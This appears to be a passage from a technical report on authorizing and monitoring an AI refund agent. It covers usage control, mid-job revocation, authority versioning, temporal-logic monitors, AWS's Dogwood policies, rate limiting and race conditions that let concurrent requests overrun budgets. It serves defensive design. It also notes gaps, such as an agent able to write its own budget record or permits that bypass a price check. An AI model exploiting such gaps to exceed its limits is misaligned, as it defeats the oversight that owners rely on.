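When the agent asks to refund $150 for the broken lamp, its *tryaccess* action moves the usage from the initial state to requesting. The system then tests the rules. If one fails, *denyaccess* moves the usage to denied. Otherwise the system makes any updates due before use, such as taking $150 off the budget, and *permitaccess* moves the usage to accessing. When the refund is complete, the agent's *endaccess* moves the usage to the end state. If a rule that must hold throughout the refund fails before then, the system's *revokeaccess* moves the usage to revoked.

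The system can make different updates after a normal end and after a revocation. For example, it might record the time used after a normal end and the reason for stopping after a revocation. It can also update an attribute after a denial, which would let the shop count refused attempts and catch an agent stuck in a loop.

For a decision and an update that both come before use, the rule is:

permitaccess(s, o, r) → once(tryaccess(s, o, r) ∧ p) ∧ once(preupdate(attribute))

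In words, if the system grants access, then p was true when the subject made the request, and the system has since updated the attribute. The system tests p at the time of the request because the update may make p false. Suppose the agent has $200 left and asks to refund $200. The request passes, but the deduction leaves nothing, so a second test of "at least $200 remains" would fail.

This choice leaves a gap between the test and the grant, when another usage could spend the same money. Zhang and colleagues describe stricter versions, including one that tests p at the moment of the grant, but adopt the least restrictive. Their formulas cover one usage at a time, leaving out interactions between overlapping usages, and treat every action as instantaneous. The gap does no harm under those assumptions, but a shop whose agents work in parallel cannot rely on them.

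### The refund budget before and after payment

The shop can store the budget as a mutable attribute of the agent, or of the whole group if several copies share it. With an update before payment, the policy is:

```
allowed if:      amount <= remaining
before payment:  remaining' = remaining - amount
```

If the attribute starts at $1,000, five refunds of $200 bring it to zero, and the system denies the sixth. The attribute must also rise as old refunds leave the 24-hour window. In UCON each update belongs to a particular use, so the attribute doesn't change while the agent is idle. The shop can get around this by calculating "remaining" from its list of recent refunds whenever a request arrives.

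The alternative is to update the attribute after payment. The two versions give the same result when refunds succeed one at a time, but they go wrong in different ways. Suppose the agent has paid out $800 and has $200 left when a customer is due a $200 refund:

| What happens | Update before payment | Update after payment |
|---|---|---|
| The payment succeeds | $1,000 paid, $0 left | $1,000 paid, $200 left until the update, then $0 |
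| The payment fails | $800 paid, but $0 left | $800 paid, $200 left |
| Another $200 request arrives while the payment is in progress | The system denies it | The system allows it, and the total reaches $1,200 |
| The system crashes between the payment and the update | No such gap, because the deduction came first | $1,000 paid, but $200 still left |

A strict budget should deduct each payment from the stored balance before the agent makes it. Updating the balance afterward can leave it too high, which lets the agent exceed the limit. Deducting first can leave the balance too low, so the agent turns away customers it could have paid, but a person can still help those customers, whereas the shop may never recover an overpayment. The shop can add a second update that restores the deducted amount once the payment service confirms that the payment failed. A payment whose outcome is unknown still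 counts, so the deduction stays.

The formal version of the later update shows how weak its guarantee is. Zhang and colleagues write:

endaccess(s, o, r) → eventually(postupdate(attribute))

The word "eventually" sets no deadline in minutes, but Zhang and colleagues require the update to happen by the next time the same subject requests the same object. If each order is a separate object, the update is due by the time the agent asks for a second refund on the lamp order. Before then, the agent can still ask for refunds on ten other orders, all of which draw on the same budget.

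Sometimes the system can deduct usage only afterwards, because it does not know the amount in advance. *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, by Park, Zhang and Sandhu, gives the example of a call made with a prepaid phone card. Before the call, the system divides the balance by the price per minute to get the time allowed, so a caller with $10 gets 20 minutes at 50 cents a minute. During the call, it counts the minutes and cuts the connection if they exceed the allowance. Afterwards, it deducts the cost from the card. But because the balance falls only when a call ends, two people using the card at once each get 20 minutes and can together spend $20. A shared token limit for agents would have the same flaw if each agent read the balance at the start and deducted its use at the end.

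A manager's approval is simpler, because the system always deducts one use. Park and colleagues give the example of Apple's early iTunes policy, which let a customer burn the same list of songs to CD ten times. The list has an attribute for the number of burns left, which the system lowers by one before each burn. The shop's approval works the same way but starts at one. If the payment then fails, the shop must decide whether to restore the approval, as it must for the budget.

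### Withdrawing permission from a running job

A refund takes a few seconds, so checking it again halfway through would achieve little, but some calls start work that runs for hours. Suppose the shop recalls a lamp and the agent has to search 18,000 old orders for the buyers. A single call starts the search at 14:00. At 100 orders a minute, it will finish at 17:00. At 15:10, the shop learns that someone has stolen the certificate that identifies the agent, and revokes it.

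If the engine decides only before the call, the revocation doesn't stop the search. The certificate was valid at 14:00, and the engine receives no later request that it could refuse. The job has read 7,000 orders by 15:10 and goes on to read the other 11,000.

UCON handles this with an authorization during use. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is an employee, Bob, who reads sensitive information with a temporary certificate. The rule is:

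always(state(s, o, r) = accessing ∧ ¬p → revokeaccess(s, o, r))

Here p means that Bob is still an employee and that his certificate is not on the organization's revocation list. If either stops being true during the access, the system revokes the access. In the shop example, the search would stop at 15:10, but whoever controls the job would still have the first 7,000 orders.

Another user's request can also end a use. In an example from Park and Sandhu, ten people may use an object at once, and when an eleventh arrives, the system ends the use that started earliest. A policy could instead cut off the user who has been idle longest, or the one with the most total use. Each version requires the system to keep a different attribute.

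In practice, "always" means whenever the system checks. Lazouski studied this problem in grids, networks in which organizations run jobs on one another's machines. Those jobs can last for days, but the common authorization systems checked permission only at the start. Where the system controls all the attributes, it can pause a job, update the values, decide again and resume. It cannot lock values that other organizations hold, so it has to request them at intervals. Checking more often uses more resources but lets fewer violations through. If the shop checked every five minutes, the search could read up to 500 more orders after the revocation. Lazouski proposes scheduling checks by risk, which is the probability that an out-of-date value has led to a wrong decision, multiplied by the harm that decision would do.

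The shop could avoid much of this by splitting the search into 180 calls of 100 orders each. The enforcement point would then get a new decision for every batch, and the revocation would take effect within about a minute if the engine had the current revocation list. Authorization during use is necessary when one call starts a job that then runs on its own. It also requires a tool with a working stop command, because otherwise the revocation can't stop the job.

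### What the model leaves to the builder

Park and Sandhu deliberately leave mechanisms out of their model. They specify when an attribute should change but not how the system should change it, and they leave the source of the values to the system's architecture. Whoever builds the system therefore has to supply several things the limit depends on.

The test and the update must be atomic, meaning that no other request can come between them. Deducting before payment does not ensure this, because two requests can both read "$200 left" before either deducts. This is stale authorization again, and a later section on overlapping actions covers ways to prevent it. The problem remains in current software. The documentation for Casbin, an access-control library with a UCON extension, says that updates should be atomic and that developers must manage sessions and monitoring properly.

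Park and Sandhu note that any system that bases decisions on attributes needs a trusted and timely source for them. Mutable attributes also need a trusted way to update them, because an agent that could write to its own budget record could raise its own limit. The shop should let only the enforcement point make deductions, and should get the outcome of a payment from the payment service instead of the agent.

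Rules about the order of actions take the most work to express, because the builder first has to turn them into attributes. In Zhang and colleagues' formulas, "once" covers only events since the current request began, so it misses an identity check that the customer passed ten minutes before the agent asked for the refund. The shop could make the check an obligation that the agent must fulfill for every refund. Or it could store "checked" as an attribute of the customer, which serves the same purpose as the security automaton's set of checked customers.

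This encoding is easy to get wrong. Park and colleagues describe a company where one clerk prepares a check and a different clerk issues it. The system stores the first clerk's identity with the check, and the issuing rule requires the second clerk's identity to differ from it. This keeps the two duties separate but may not enforce their order. If the stored identity starts out empty, every clerk's identity differs from it, so a clerk could issue a check that nobody had prepared. To prevent this, the company also needs an attribute that records which steps are complete. Each further rule about order may need another attribute and its own updates, and UCON has no built-in check for missing ones. With the temporal logic in the next section, the policy author writes the order directly and the monitor keeps the records.

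### U-XACML, a policy language for usage control

Lazouski's thesis describes U-XACML, a policy language for usage control. It extends XACML, a widely used standard for writing access policies in XML. Each rule in an XACML policy has a target, which specifies the requests the rule applies to, and conditions that those requests must meet. Standard XACML evaluates the rules once, when the request arrives.

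U-XACML's main additions are a DecisionTime field and an AttrUpdates element. Each condition or obligation has a DecisionTime, which is "pre" if the system should evaluate it once before use and "on" if it must hold throughout. AttrUpdates lists the changes to make to attributes. Targets may test only immutable attributes, so tests of attributes that can change during use have to go into conditions, which the system can evaluate again.

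The shop's budget would be a "pre" condition with an update that deducts the refund. A U-XACML policy therefore includes the deduction as well as the test, unlike the Cedar policy that received a running total. The U-XACML text shows when the total should change, but not whether the software makes the change atomically. For the recall search, the certificate would need a "pre" condition so that the job cannot start without it, and an "on" condition so that the job stops when the shop revokes it.

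Lazouski also built a prototype in Globus Toolkit, the most common software for setting up grids at the time. It controls access at two levels. One part decides who may start a job and can later end it, and the other monitors the running job's calls to the operating system. The two share attributes, so a violation at either level can stop the job. Lazouski, Martinelli and Mori, in *A Prototype for Enforcing Usage Control Policies Based on XACML*, later built a prototype from web services, with a method for fetching mutable attributes. Carniani, D'Arenzo and colleagues (2016), in *Usage Control on Cloud systems*, added usage control to the cloud platform OpenNebula, where it can revoke access already in progress. These systems show that working software can make access decisions during use, although none of them controlled an AI agent.

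### Versions of an agent's authority

Wei and Xiong call UCON the closest ancestor of their own access model for agents, but say it did not anticipate subjects that choose their own operations or effects that occur in other people's systems. A permission can also stop being justified even though the agent's identity and budget have not changed. For example, a shop that has tested its refund agent only on ordinary days has no evidence about how it behaves during a product recall.

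Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, extends usage control to cover such changes. UCON asks whether a particular use may continue. Shajari's system asks how much authority the agent should have at all, given the current evidence about it. The owner first sets a ceiling that the agent's authority can never exceed. The system then works out the agent's current authority in three steps:

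1. It selects the evidence that is both valid and applicable. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains a valid test after a crash, but it no longer applies to the conditions the agent faces.
2. It determines which claims about the agent this evidence still supports.
3. It applies the owner's policy to those claims. The result might be full autonomy, a lower limit, a requirement for human approval, or permission only to make recommendations.

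Whenever the result changes, the system increases a version number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch. Every approval records the version under which the system granted it. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits it, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, even though nobody edited a policy and the agent itself may be unchanged. The lower limit moves the agent to version 42. The enforcement point compares the two version numbers and rejects the order, which then needs a complete new authorization under version 42. Without this check, a worker that treated the approval as final would send the order.

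In Zhang and colleagues' formalization of UCON, access begins as soon as the system permits it, so there is no state for an action that has permission but has not started. Agents' actions often wait in queues or for retries, and a rule that applies only during use would not cover them while they wait.

The version number changes only when the agent's overall authority does, but a manager might withdraw approval for one refund and leave the agent's general limits the same. Shajari therefore adds an optional second version number that tracks the facts behind a particular action. Neither number is enough if the authority can change between the final comparison and the payment, so the comparison and the payment must form one protected step, for example within a database transaction. The system must also learn of the change. If nobody reports that the market has crashed, the version stays at 41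 and the order goes through.

Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios in one simulated trading domain. The prototype's gateway rejected out-of-date orders before they reached a simulated broker, and the agent's authority shrank and recovered as the evidence changed. The tests did not include the stronger protection that applies at the moment an action takes effect, and Shajari does not claim that the results carry over to other domains or that the system prevents harmful behavior in general. The version check is the easiest part for the shop to adopt, because it only requires storing a number with each approval and checking it just before payment.

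## Monitoring action sequences with temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. The shop can use it to write "no refund before an identity check" directly as a formula, instead of turning the rule into a stored attribute and writing every update that keeps the attribute correct, as usage control required. Software then generates a monitor from the formula and determines what the monitor has to store.

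### Formulas about the future and the past

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a history as a single sequence of moments. At each moment, basic facts such as "the agent requests a refund" or "a manager approves" are true or false. Formulas combine these facts with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and with temporal operators that refer to other moments. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) builds the logic from two temporal operators. "Next F" is true if F holds at the following moment. "F until G" is true if G holds now or later and F holds at every moment until then. Other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually G" means "true until G", and "always F" means that F never fails.

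These operators look forward, and their formulas describe runs that never end. That suits someone who wants to prove facts about a program's design before running it. An enforcement point has to decide on a refund now and knows only what has happened so far, so it needs operators that look back:

- "Previously F" is true if F held at the event before this one.
- "Once F" is true if F holds now or held at any earlier event.
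- "F since G" is true if G holds now or held at some earlier event, and F has held at every event after that.

The shop's identity rule becomes "always, if the agent requests a refund, then once an identity check passed". Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, writes "a before b" in the same form. He also shows that the safety properties are exactly the rules of the form "always P", where P is a test on the history so far. An enforcement point that only refuses calls can enforce only safety properties, so it never needs a formula about the future. However, P can be any test on the history, and LTL's past operators can express only some of these tests. For example, they cannot add up amounts of money.

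"Previously" needs a convention for the first event, which has nothing before it. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), assume that whatever is true at the first event was also true just before it. This is a sensible guess for the programs they were testing, which were already running, but a bad one for the rule "never two refunds in a row". If a session's first event is a refund, the monitor acts as if another refund came before it and reports a violation. This rule needs "previously" to be false at the first event.

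### Looking back one event at a time

The definition of "since" refers to the whole history, but a monitor can calculate its value from the current event and one stored answer. "F since G" is true now in either of two cases:

1. G holds now.
2. F holds now, and "F since G" was true one event earlier.

If G doesn't hold now, the event that made it true must lie further back. F must then have held at every event from there up to the present, which is what the second case checks. Writing v for the value of the whole formula and numbering the events i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

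vᵢ = Gᵢ or (Fᵢ and vᵢ₋₁), with v₀ = false

The monitor has to store only vᵢ₋₁ from the past, so one bit of memory is enough however long the history gets. "Once G" works the same way, because it means "true since G".

Havelund and Roşu wrote a program that turns any past-time formula into a monitor of this kind. The program numbers the formula's parts, and the monitor evaluates the innermost ones first. One array holds each part's current value and another holds its value one event earlier. After each event, the monitor copies the first array into the second. A formula with six parts therefore needs 12 bits, and the work per event is proportional to the formula's length. Their tool, built at NASA, checked Java programs and reported violations after they occurred. An enforcement point can do the same calculation before a call runs, treating the proposed call as the latest event and allowing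 it only if the formula holds.

The shop's approval rule can be written with one "since". An approval is available if no refund has completed since the last approval, so F is "no refund completes" and G is "a manager approves". The table tracks one order for which every refund needs an approval.

| | Event | A manager approves (G) | A refund completes | No refund completes (F) | Value one event earlier | Value now | Decision |
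|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests a refund | No | No | Yes | False | False | Refuse |
| 2 | A manager approves | Yes | No | Yes | False | True | |
| 3 | The agent requests a refund | No | No | Yes | True | True | Allow |
| 4 | The payment fails | No | No | Yes | True | True | |
| 5 | The agent requests a refund | No | No | Yes | True | True | Allow |
| 6 | The refund completes | No | Yes | No | True | False | |
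| 7 | The agent requests a refund | No | No | Yes | False | False | Refuse |

The failed payment at event 4 leaves the approval available, so the agent can try again without asking the manager again. A shop that wanted each approval to cover only one attempt would need a different formula.

A single bit cannot count approvals, so if a manager approves two refunds before the agent makes either, the first completed refund sets the bit to false and the second approval is lost. The formula also does not check which order an approval was for, so approval to refund a lamp would permit a refund for a sofa. A second request that arrives between events 5 and 6 would also pass, because no refund has completed yet. The next section deals with such overlaps.

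### Adding time windows

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each operator. The shop can then write "once within 30 minutes, an identity check passed". A monitor can evaluate this for one customer using only the time of the latest successful check, because if that check is too old, all earlier ones are too.

Monitoring a rule takes more memory if it sets a minimum age for an event. Suppose the shop allows a refund only if the customer asked for it between ten minutes and 24 hours ago, and a customer asks at 10:00 and again at 10:08. At 10:12 only the first request qualifies, and at 10:05 the next morning only the second does, so the monitor has to keep both times. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) describes monitors as networks with one node for each operator. A node without a time interval has a fixed amount of state, while a node with one maintains a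 set of time intervals that can grow and shrink.

The growth is bounded if there is a maximum event rate. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) gives a monitor whose main array grows with the length of the formula, the sum of its time constants and the number of events that can occur in one unit of time. For a given formula, the average time per event is constant over a long history. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives a similar bound for several kinds of formula about continuous measurements, with memory proportional to the largest number of readings in any window. An agent that makes ten calls a minute can put 600 events into a one-hour window and 14,400 into a 24-hour window. Either number is easy to store for one agent, but a monitor for thousands of agents has to store that many events for each.

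### Adding values, counts and sums

So far each fact is simply true or false. The rule "check this customer before refunding this customer" needs variables, so that the monitor can match a value in one call with a value in an earlier one. Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, adds variables and the phrases "for every" and "there exists" to MTL. In MFOTL the shop can write:

```
always, for every customer c and amount a:
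  refund(c, a)  ->  once within 30 minutes, check_passed(c)
```

*From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes how MonPoly, a monitor for this logic, handles such a formula. MonPoly treats each event as a small database that the formula can query. The recurrence for "since" still works, but it now updates a table of values instead of a bit. For one-use approvals, the table lists the orders with an unused approval:

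unused now = approved now ∪ (unused before − refunded now)

This solves the problem of the lamp and the sofa. If each approval also has its own number and the refund request includes that number, the monitor can tell apart two approvals for the same order.

The monitor's memory use now depends on how many different values appear. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) proves that, for a restricted class of formulas, a monitor's memory is at most polynomial in the number of data values seen so far. If an identity check never expires, the table grows with every new customer, whereas a 30-minute window lets the monitor delete old entries.

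Variables also limit which formulas a monitor can handle. "Customer c has not passed a check" is true of everyone who has never contacted the shop, and a monitor cannot list all those people. It can handle "The agent requests a refund for c, and c has not passed a check", because the request supplies the value of c. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) avoids infinite lists by assuming that each fact in the input holds for only finitely many values. *DejaVu*, another monitor, stores sets of values in binary decision diagrams, a compact encoding that can represent very large sets. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion-detection systems reason about time, standard MFOTL also has no recursive definitions. The shop could not use it to track a customer's data as it is copied from file to file any number of times. VeriMon, a monitor that has been formally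 proved correct, adds a form of recursion.

To enforce the $1,000 budget, a formula must also add up the refunds in its window. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) extended MFOTL with operators modeled on the counts and sums of the database language SQL. The resulting rules can be intricate. One in *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* defines a peak as a withdrawal at least twice the user's average over the last 31 days, and allows each user five peaks in that time. The same paper reports that such formulas were easier to maintain than the equivalent MySQL queries, which were much longer.

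| Addition | Refund rule that needs it | What the monitor stores | Work per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-time operators alone | Has any refund completed since the last approval? | One bit per temporal operator | Proportional to the length of the formula |
| Time windows | An identity check in the last 30 minutes | At most the times of the events in the window | Constant on average for a given formula |
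| Variables | A check on the same customer | A table of the values seen | Depends on the size of the tables |
| Counts and sums | $1,000 in any 24 hours | The time and amount of each refund in the window | Adding the new refund and removing expired ones |

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A past-time formula is either true or false at every event, as an enforcement point requires. The shop also has a rule that a notice must follow every refund. Because this rule depends on future events, it may be neither true nor false in the middle of a session.

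Andreas Bauer and colleagues introduced a version of LTL with three verdicts, which Amjad and colleagues analyze. Given the history so far:

- A rule is satisfied if every possible continuation satisfies it.
- It is violated if no possible continuation satisfies it.
- Otherwise it is undecided.

The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are therefore final. Amjad and colleagues prefer to regard "undecided" as the lack of a truth value rather than a third truth value. The table gives the verdicts on three rules during a session with one customer. The last column shows the third rule under a different set of verdicts, for sessions that eventually end.

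| Latest event | No refund before an identity check | At least one notice | A notice after every refund | The same rule, if the session will end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session opens | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Currently satisfied |
| The identity check passes | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided | Currently satisfied |
| A refund completes | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided | Currently violated |
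| The agent sends a notice | Satisfied | Satisfied | Undecided | Currently satisfied |
| A second refund completes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Undecided | Currently violated |

The third rule, on notification, stays undecided however long the monitor runs, so the three verdicts give the shop no information about it. After any history, the agent could still satisfy the rule by sending the notices it owes and making no more refunds, or violate it by making another refund and never sending the notice.

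Because real sessions end, a monitor can report whether a rule would be satisfied if the session stopped now. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts for finite runs. A rule is currently satisfied if ending the run now would satisfy it but continuing could break it. It is currently violated if ending the run now would break it but continuing could satisfy it. Permanently satisfied and permanently violated verdicts hold whatever happens next. If the session in the table ends after the second refund, the final verdict is "currently violated". Until then, this verdict shows that a customer is still waiting, and the shop could use it to keep the agent from closing the session.

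Such verdicts are harder to compute than the value of a past-time formula because the monitor has to account for every possible continuation. It cannot simply combine the verdicts on a formula's parts. Amjad and colleagues illustrate this with a formula of the form "eventually a, or eventually not a". For example, "at some moment the payment service is up, or at some moment it is down" is certain to be true from the start, even though both halves are still undecided.

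The usual method is to build an automaton from the formula in advance, with a verdict attached to each state. According to Winkler and colleagues, building it can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. Their alternative, progression, rewrites the formula after each event into what remains to be checked. For example, "always a, and eventually b" becomes "always a" once b has happened. A solver then tests whether any continuation could satisfy the remaining formula. On rules without arithmetic, progression handled 18% more benchmarks than the automaton method, which timed out on large formulas. Where both finished, the automaton was about twice as fast. Run in parallel, the two methods handled about 30% more benchmarks than the automaton alone.

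Arithmetic makes the problem undecidable, so no algorithm can produce the correct verdict in every case. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) identifies classes of rules with numbers and database lookups for which an algorithm does exist. In the paper's example, an agent watches offers for concert tickets and must always keep the cheapest one so far. Its owner also expects it to end up with a particular ticket that costs €100, which becomes impossible once the agent bookmarks a cheaper one. The paper's monitor reports a permanent violation immediately, while a monitor that looks only at past events would not report one until the end. A shop can refuse a refund that would exceed the budget by checking only past events, but early warning of this kind could show that a refund agent's task has become impossible within the remaining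 budget, so that a person can take over sooner.

### Dogwood, a policy language with temporal conditions

AWS released Dogwood as open source in August 2026, and its AgentCore service uses the language to authorize agents' calls. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's temporal conditions are based on a subset of MFOTL, with shorthand operators for common patterns. A Dogwood policy looks like a Cedar policy with an extra clause, "when temporal". Before Cedar makes its decision, the interpreter checks this clause against the recorded events and puts the result in a field of the request's context. This is similar to the earlier workaround in which the shop's application supplied a running total, except that the policy engine computes the value from its own record, so the application doesn't have to maintain it.

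The record contains three kinds of event, which AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines as follows:

| Event kind | When the engine records it | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| request | It authorizes a call | The call's inputs |
| response | The tool returns successfully | The call's inputs and outputs |
| error | A policy denies the call, or the tool returns an error | The call's inputs |

Three of the shop's rules translate as follows, with AWS's long action names shortened. The first requires a successful identity check on the same customer in the last 30 minutes:

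```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m Action::"check_identity"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.verified: true,
    input.customerId: context.input.customerId
  }
};
```

"Formerly" is Dogwood's word for "once". The policy tests the tool's output for "verified" because the agent writes the inputs. The last condition requires the customer in the earlier check to be the same as in the current request. The agent also supplies that customer number, so the refund tool must confirm that the order belongs to that customer.

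The second rule is the one-use approval from the worked table, now tied to an order:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless temporal {
  !Action::"refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId
  }
  since within 24h Action::"approve_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.approved: true,
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId
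  }
};
```

As written, the rule requires an approval for every refund. An ordinary Cedar condition on the amount would limit it to larger refunds. The shop must also ensure that only managers can call the approval tool.

The third rule is the budget:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (i: Timepoint). where
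      (formerly within 24h (Action::"refund"::request{
        eventResource: resource, input.amount: dollars
      } && tp(i)))) == spent
    && spent > 1000
};
```

The variable i stands for an event's position in the history, so five refunds of $200 count as five separate amounts. The sum includes the request the engine is deciding on, so the fifth $200 refund passes and the sixth fails. AWS's example uses "greater than or equal to", which here would stop the agent at $800.

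This policy differs slightly from the shop's rule, which leaves out payments that definitely failed. The policy sums requests, so it includes them. If two of five authorized refunds fail, the shop has paid out $600, but the engine counts $1,000 and refuses the next refund. Summing responses instead would leave out payments still in progress, and InfoQ describes how concurrent transfers can then exceed a limit. Summing requests is therefore better for a strict budget. The sum also covers only one session, a restriction discussed in a later section.

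AWS allows up to 25 temporal policies per policy engine and three temporal operators per policy. No window can exceed 24 hours, which is just long enough for the shop's daily budget but too short for a weekly one. Every temporal condition needs a window, so an identity check cannot stay valid indefinitely.

### Rules that block themselves

Suppose the shop wants the agent to wait at least a minute between refunds. A natural first attempt forbids a refund if there was a refund request within the last minute. With this policy, the agent can never make a refund:

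1. The agent requests its first refund at 10:00.
2. The engine includes that request in the history it evaluates.
3. The engine looks for a refund request in the last minute and finds the one from step 2.
4. The policy forbids the refund. The same thing happens at 10:05 and at every later attempt.

This happens because "once" includes the present moment, so the current call can match itself. AWS recommends matching on responses instead. The current call has no response yet, so the condition matches only completed refunds.

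The same mistake is possible with one-use approvals. If the policy said "no refund request since the approval", the current request would make "no refund request" false. The current event is not an approval either, so neither case of the recurrence for "since" would hold, and the engine would refuse every refund. The budget rule, by contrast, must include the current request, because the engine has to check what the total would be if it allowed the refund.

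The engine records a response only when the call completes, so an agent that requests a refund before the approval is recorded will be refused. AWS advises waiting for the first call's response before sending the second. A call that a policy denies produces an error event, not a response, so the shop also needs ordinary permits for the identity check and the approval. Without them, no refund could satisfy these rules.

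### What temporal conditions cost

Besides the loss of Cedar's automated analysis, InfoQ reports two drawbacks that AWS acknowledges: the service has to store events, and the time to evaluate a condition can depend on the length of the event log. The loss of analysis matters most to the people who write the rules. When AWS explained why it chose Cedar, it argued that policies at the gateway scale only if people can reason about them more easily than about the agent's behavior.

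A monitor evaluates a formula on one history that has already happened, whereas a solver comparing two policies must determine whether any possible history is allowed by one and refused by the other. *SoK* notes that the corresponding question for first-order temporal logic in general, whether any history satisfies a given formula, is undecidable. A solver can still settle many particular cases, as AWS's newer Greenlight service attempts to do, but unlike Cedar's solver, it is not guaranteed to give an answer every time.

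It is easy to make mistakes in temporal policies, and AWS's launch post for the feature contains some. Its example is a banking agent whose trades must meet several limits, including a price lookup just before the trade, a session total below $60,000, and an advisor's approval for large amounts. In the post, each limit is a separate permit. Dogwood, like Cedar, allows a call if any permit matches and no forbid does. The approval policy permits every trade under $25,000, so if a bank loaded all the policies together, the agent could make any number of $20,000 trades without looking up a price. Each permit enforces its limit only if no other permit covers the same trade. The shop's three rules above are forbids because forbids apply whatever else the policy set permits. AWS's documentation also shows how to put several conditions into one permit, which then requires all of them.

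Another policy in the post is meant to stop the agent from trading once 15 minutes have passed without contact from an advisor. It does the reverse, because it permits trades "unless" there was contact in the last 15 minutes. Testing it on two short histories, one with contact three minutes before the trade and one with contact 20 minutes before, is enough to reveal the error.

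## Enforcing budgets and rate limits when actions overlap

The shop can state a limit precisely and still exceed it, because agents often make several calls at once. If two refunds start before either finishes, the system may check both against the same total. The shop therefore has to choose a counting method that allows the right number of refunds and keep the count correct while payments are in progress.

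### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

*Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) compares three common rate-limiting algorithms. The algorithms give different results for the shop's rule of three refunds in five minutes.

A fixed-window algorithm divides time into five-minute periods, counts the refunds in the current period, and resets the count to zero when a new one begins. If the agent makes three refunds in the last two seconds before 10:05 and three more in the first two seconds after, the algorithm allows all six within four seconds because each period contains only three.

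A sliding window stores the time of each recent refund. When a request arrives, the monitor deletes times more than five minutes old and allows the request if fewer than three remain. After three refunds just before 10:05, the agent has to wait until just before 10:10 for the next.

A token bucket holds up to three tokens, and each refund uses one. The bucket gains one token every 100 seconds. If it is full at 10:00:00, the agent can make three refunds at once, a fourth at 10:01:40 and a fifth at 10:03:20. A one-token bucket would keep to the rule, but the agent would have to wait 100 seconds between refunds.

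| Algorithm | Most refunds in under five minutes | Memory for each limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 6 | 16 bytes |
| Sliding window | 3 | 24 bytes |
| Token bucket | 5 | 16 bytes |

The memory figures use Guan's assumption that each stored number or time takes eight bytes. A sliding window needs eight bytes for every request the limit allows, so a service that allows each of its million users 100 requests needs 800 MB, compared with 16 MB for the other two algorithms. Such a service may reasonably accept a few requests over the limit to save memory. A shop with a few agents would save only eight bytes per limit by doing the same, so it should use the sliding window.

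Small details can still make a sliding window miscount requests. Of Guan's two versions, the basic one still counts a request that is exactly five minutes old, while the one for the Redis database does not. The Redis version also stores each request under its timestamp, so two refunds with the same timestamp would count as one. Giving each refund its own identifier solves this.

The $1,000 budget also needs a sliding window. Each refund's time and amount take 16 bytes, so a list of up to 864 refunds takes about 14 kilobytes. If that were too much, the shop could store one subtotal for each clock hour and add up the latest 25. A refund made at 10:05 on Monday would then count until 11:00 on Tuesday, 55 minutes longer than necessary. The agent would sometimes have to wait to use money that should already be available, but it could never exceed the budget.

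All these algorithms read a count, compare it with the limit and write a new count. If the limit is three refunds and two requests both read a count of two before either writes, both pass and the agent makes four refunds. Guan prevents this by putting the cleanup, count and insertion into one script, which Redis runs as a single step.

### Stale authorization

That race is a case of stale authorization, in which a system acts on an "allow" after the state that justified it has changed. Peng illustrates it with a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's:

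| Step | Transfer from Alice's account | Transfer from Bob's account | Team's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 9 + 1 is within 10, so allow | | 9 |
| 2 | | Check: 9 + 1 is within 10, so allow | 9 |
| 3 | Pay 1 credit | | 10 |
| 4 | | Pay 1 credit | 11 |

Both checks were correct when the system made them. A database that looks for conflicts only at the account level would find none, since the transfers change different accounts. They conflict because each transfer changes the team total that the other's check has already read.

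Peng defines a standard of correctness called policy-state serializability. Overlapping actions must have the same results as if they had run one at a time in some order, with the system checking each action against the state just before it. In this example, whichever transfer goes first brings the total to 10, so the system must deny the other.

The error grows with the number of simultaneous requests. If the shop has refunded $800 and ten copies of the agent each request $200 at the same moment, all ten requests can pass, bringing the total to $2,800. This can happen even under usage control's rule of deducting before payment.

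Counting only finished actions creates the same problem. InfoQ reports an example from AWS's announcement of Dogwood, in which three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A policy that sums responses allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed when the policy is checked. A policy that sums requests allows the first two and denies the third, which would bring the total to $6,000.

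*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for access to online services, shows how easily this mistake can enter a specification. Its formula requires the cost of all accepted requests to stay within the daily budget, but its procedure calculates the day's spending from "settled or consumed" records. The formula and procedure agree only if no accepted payment is still waiting to settle, so the design also has to prevent a second check from running during that wait.

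Counting payments against the budget when they are requested prevents the overrun, but it also counts payments that later fail. To return those amounts to the budget, the shop needs to record payments in progress separately from completed payments.

### Reserve, act, then settle or release

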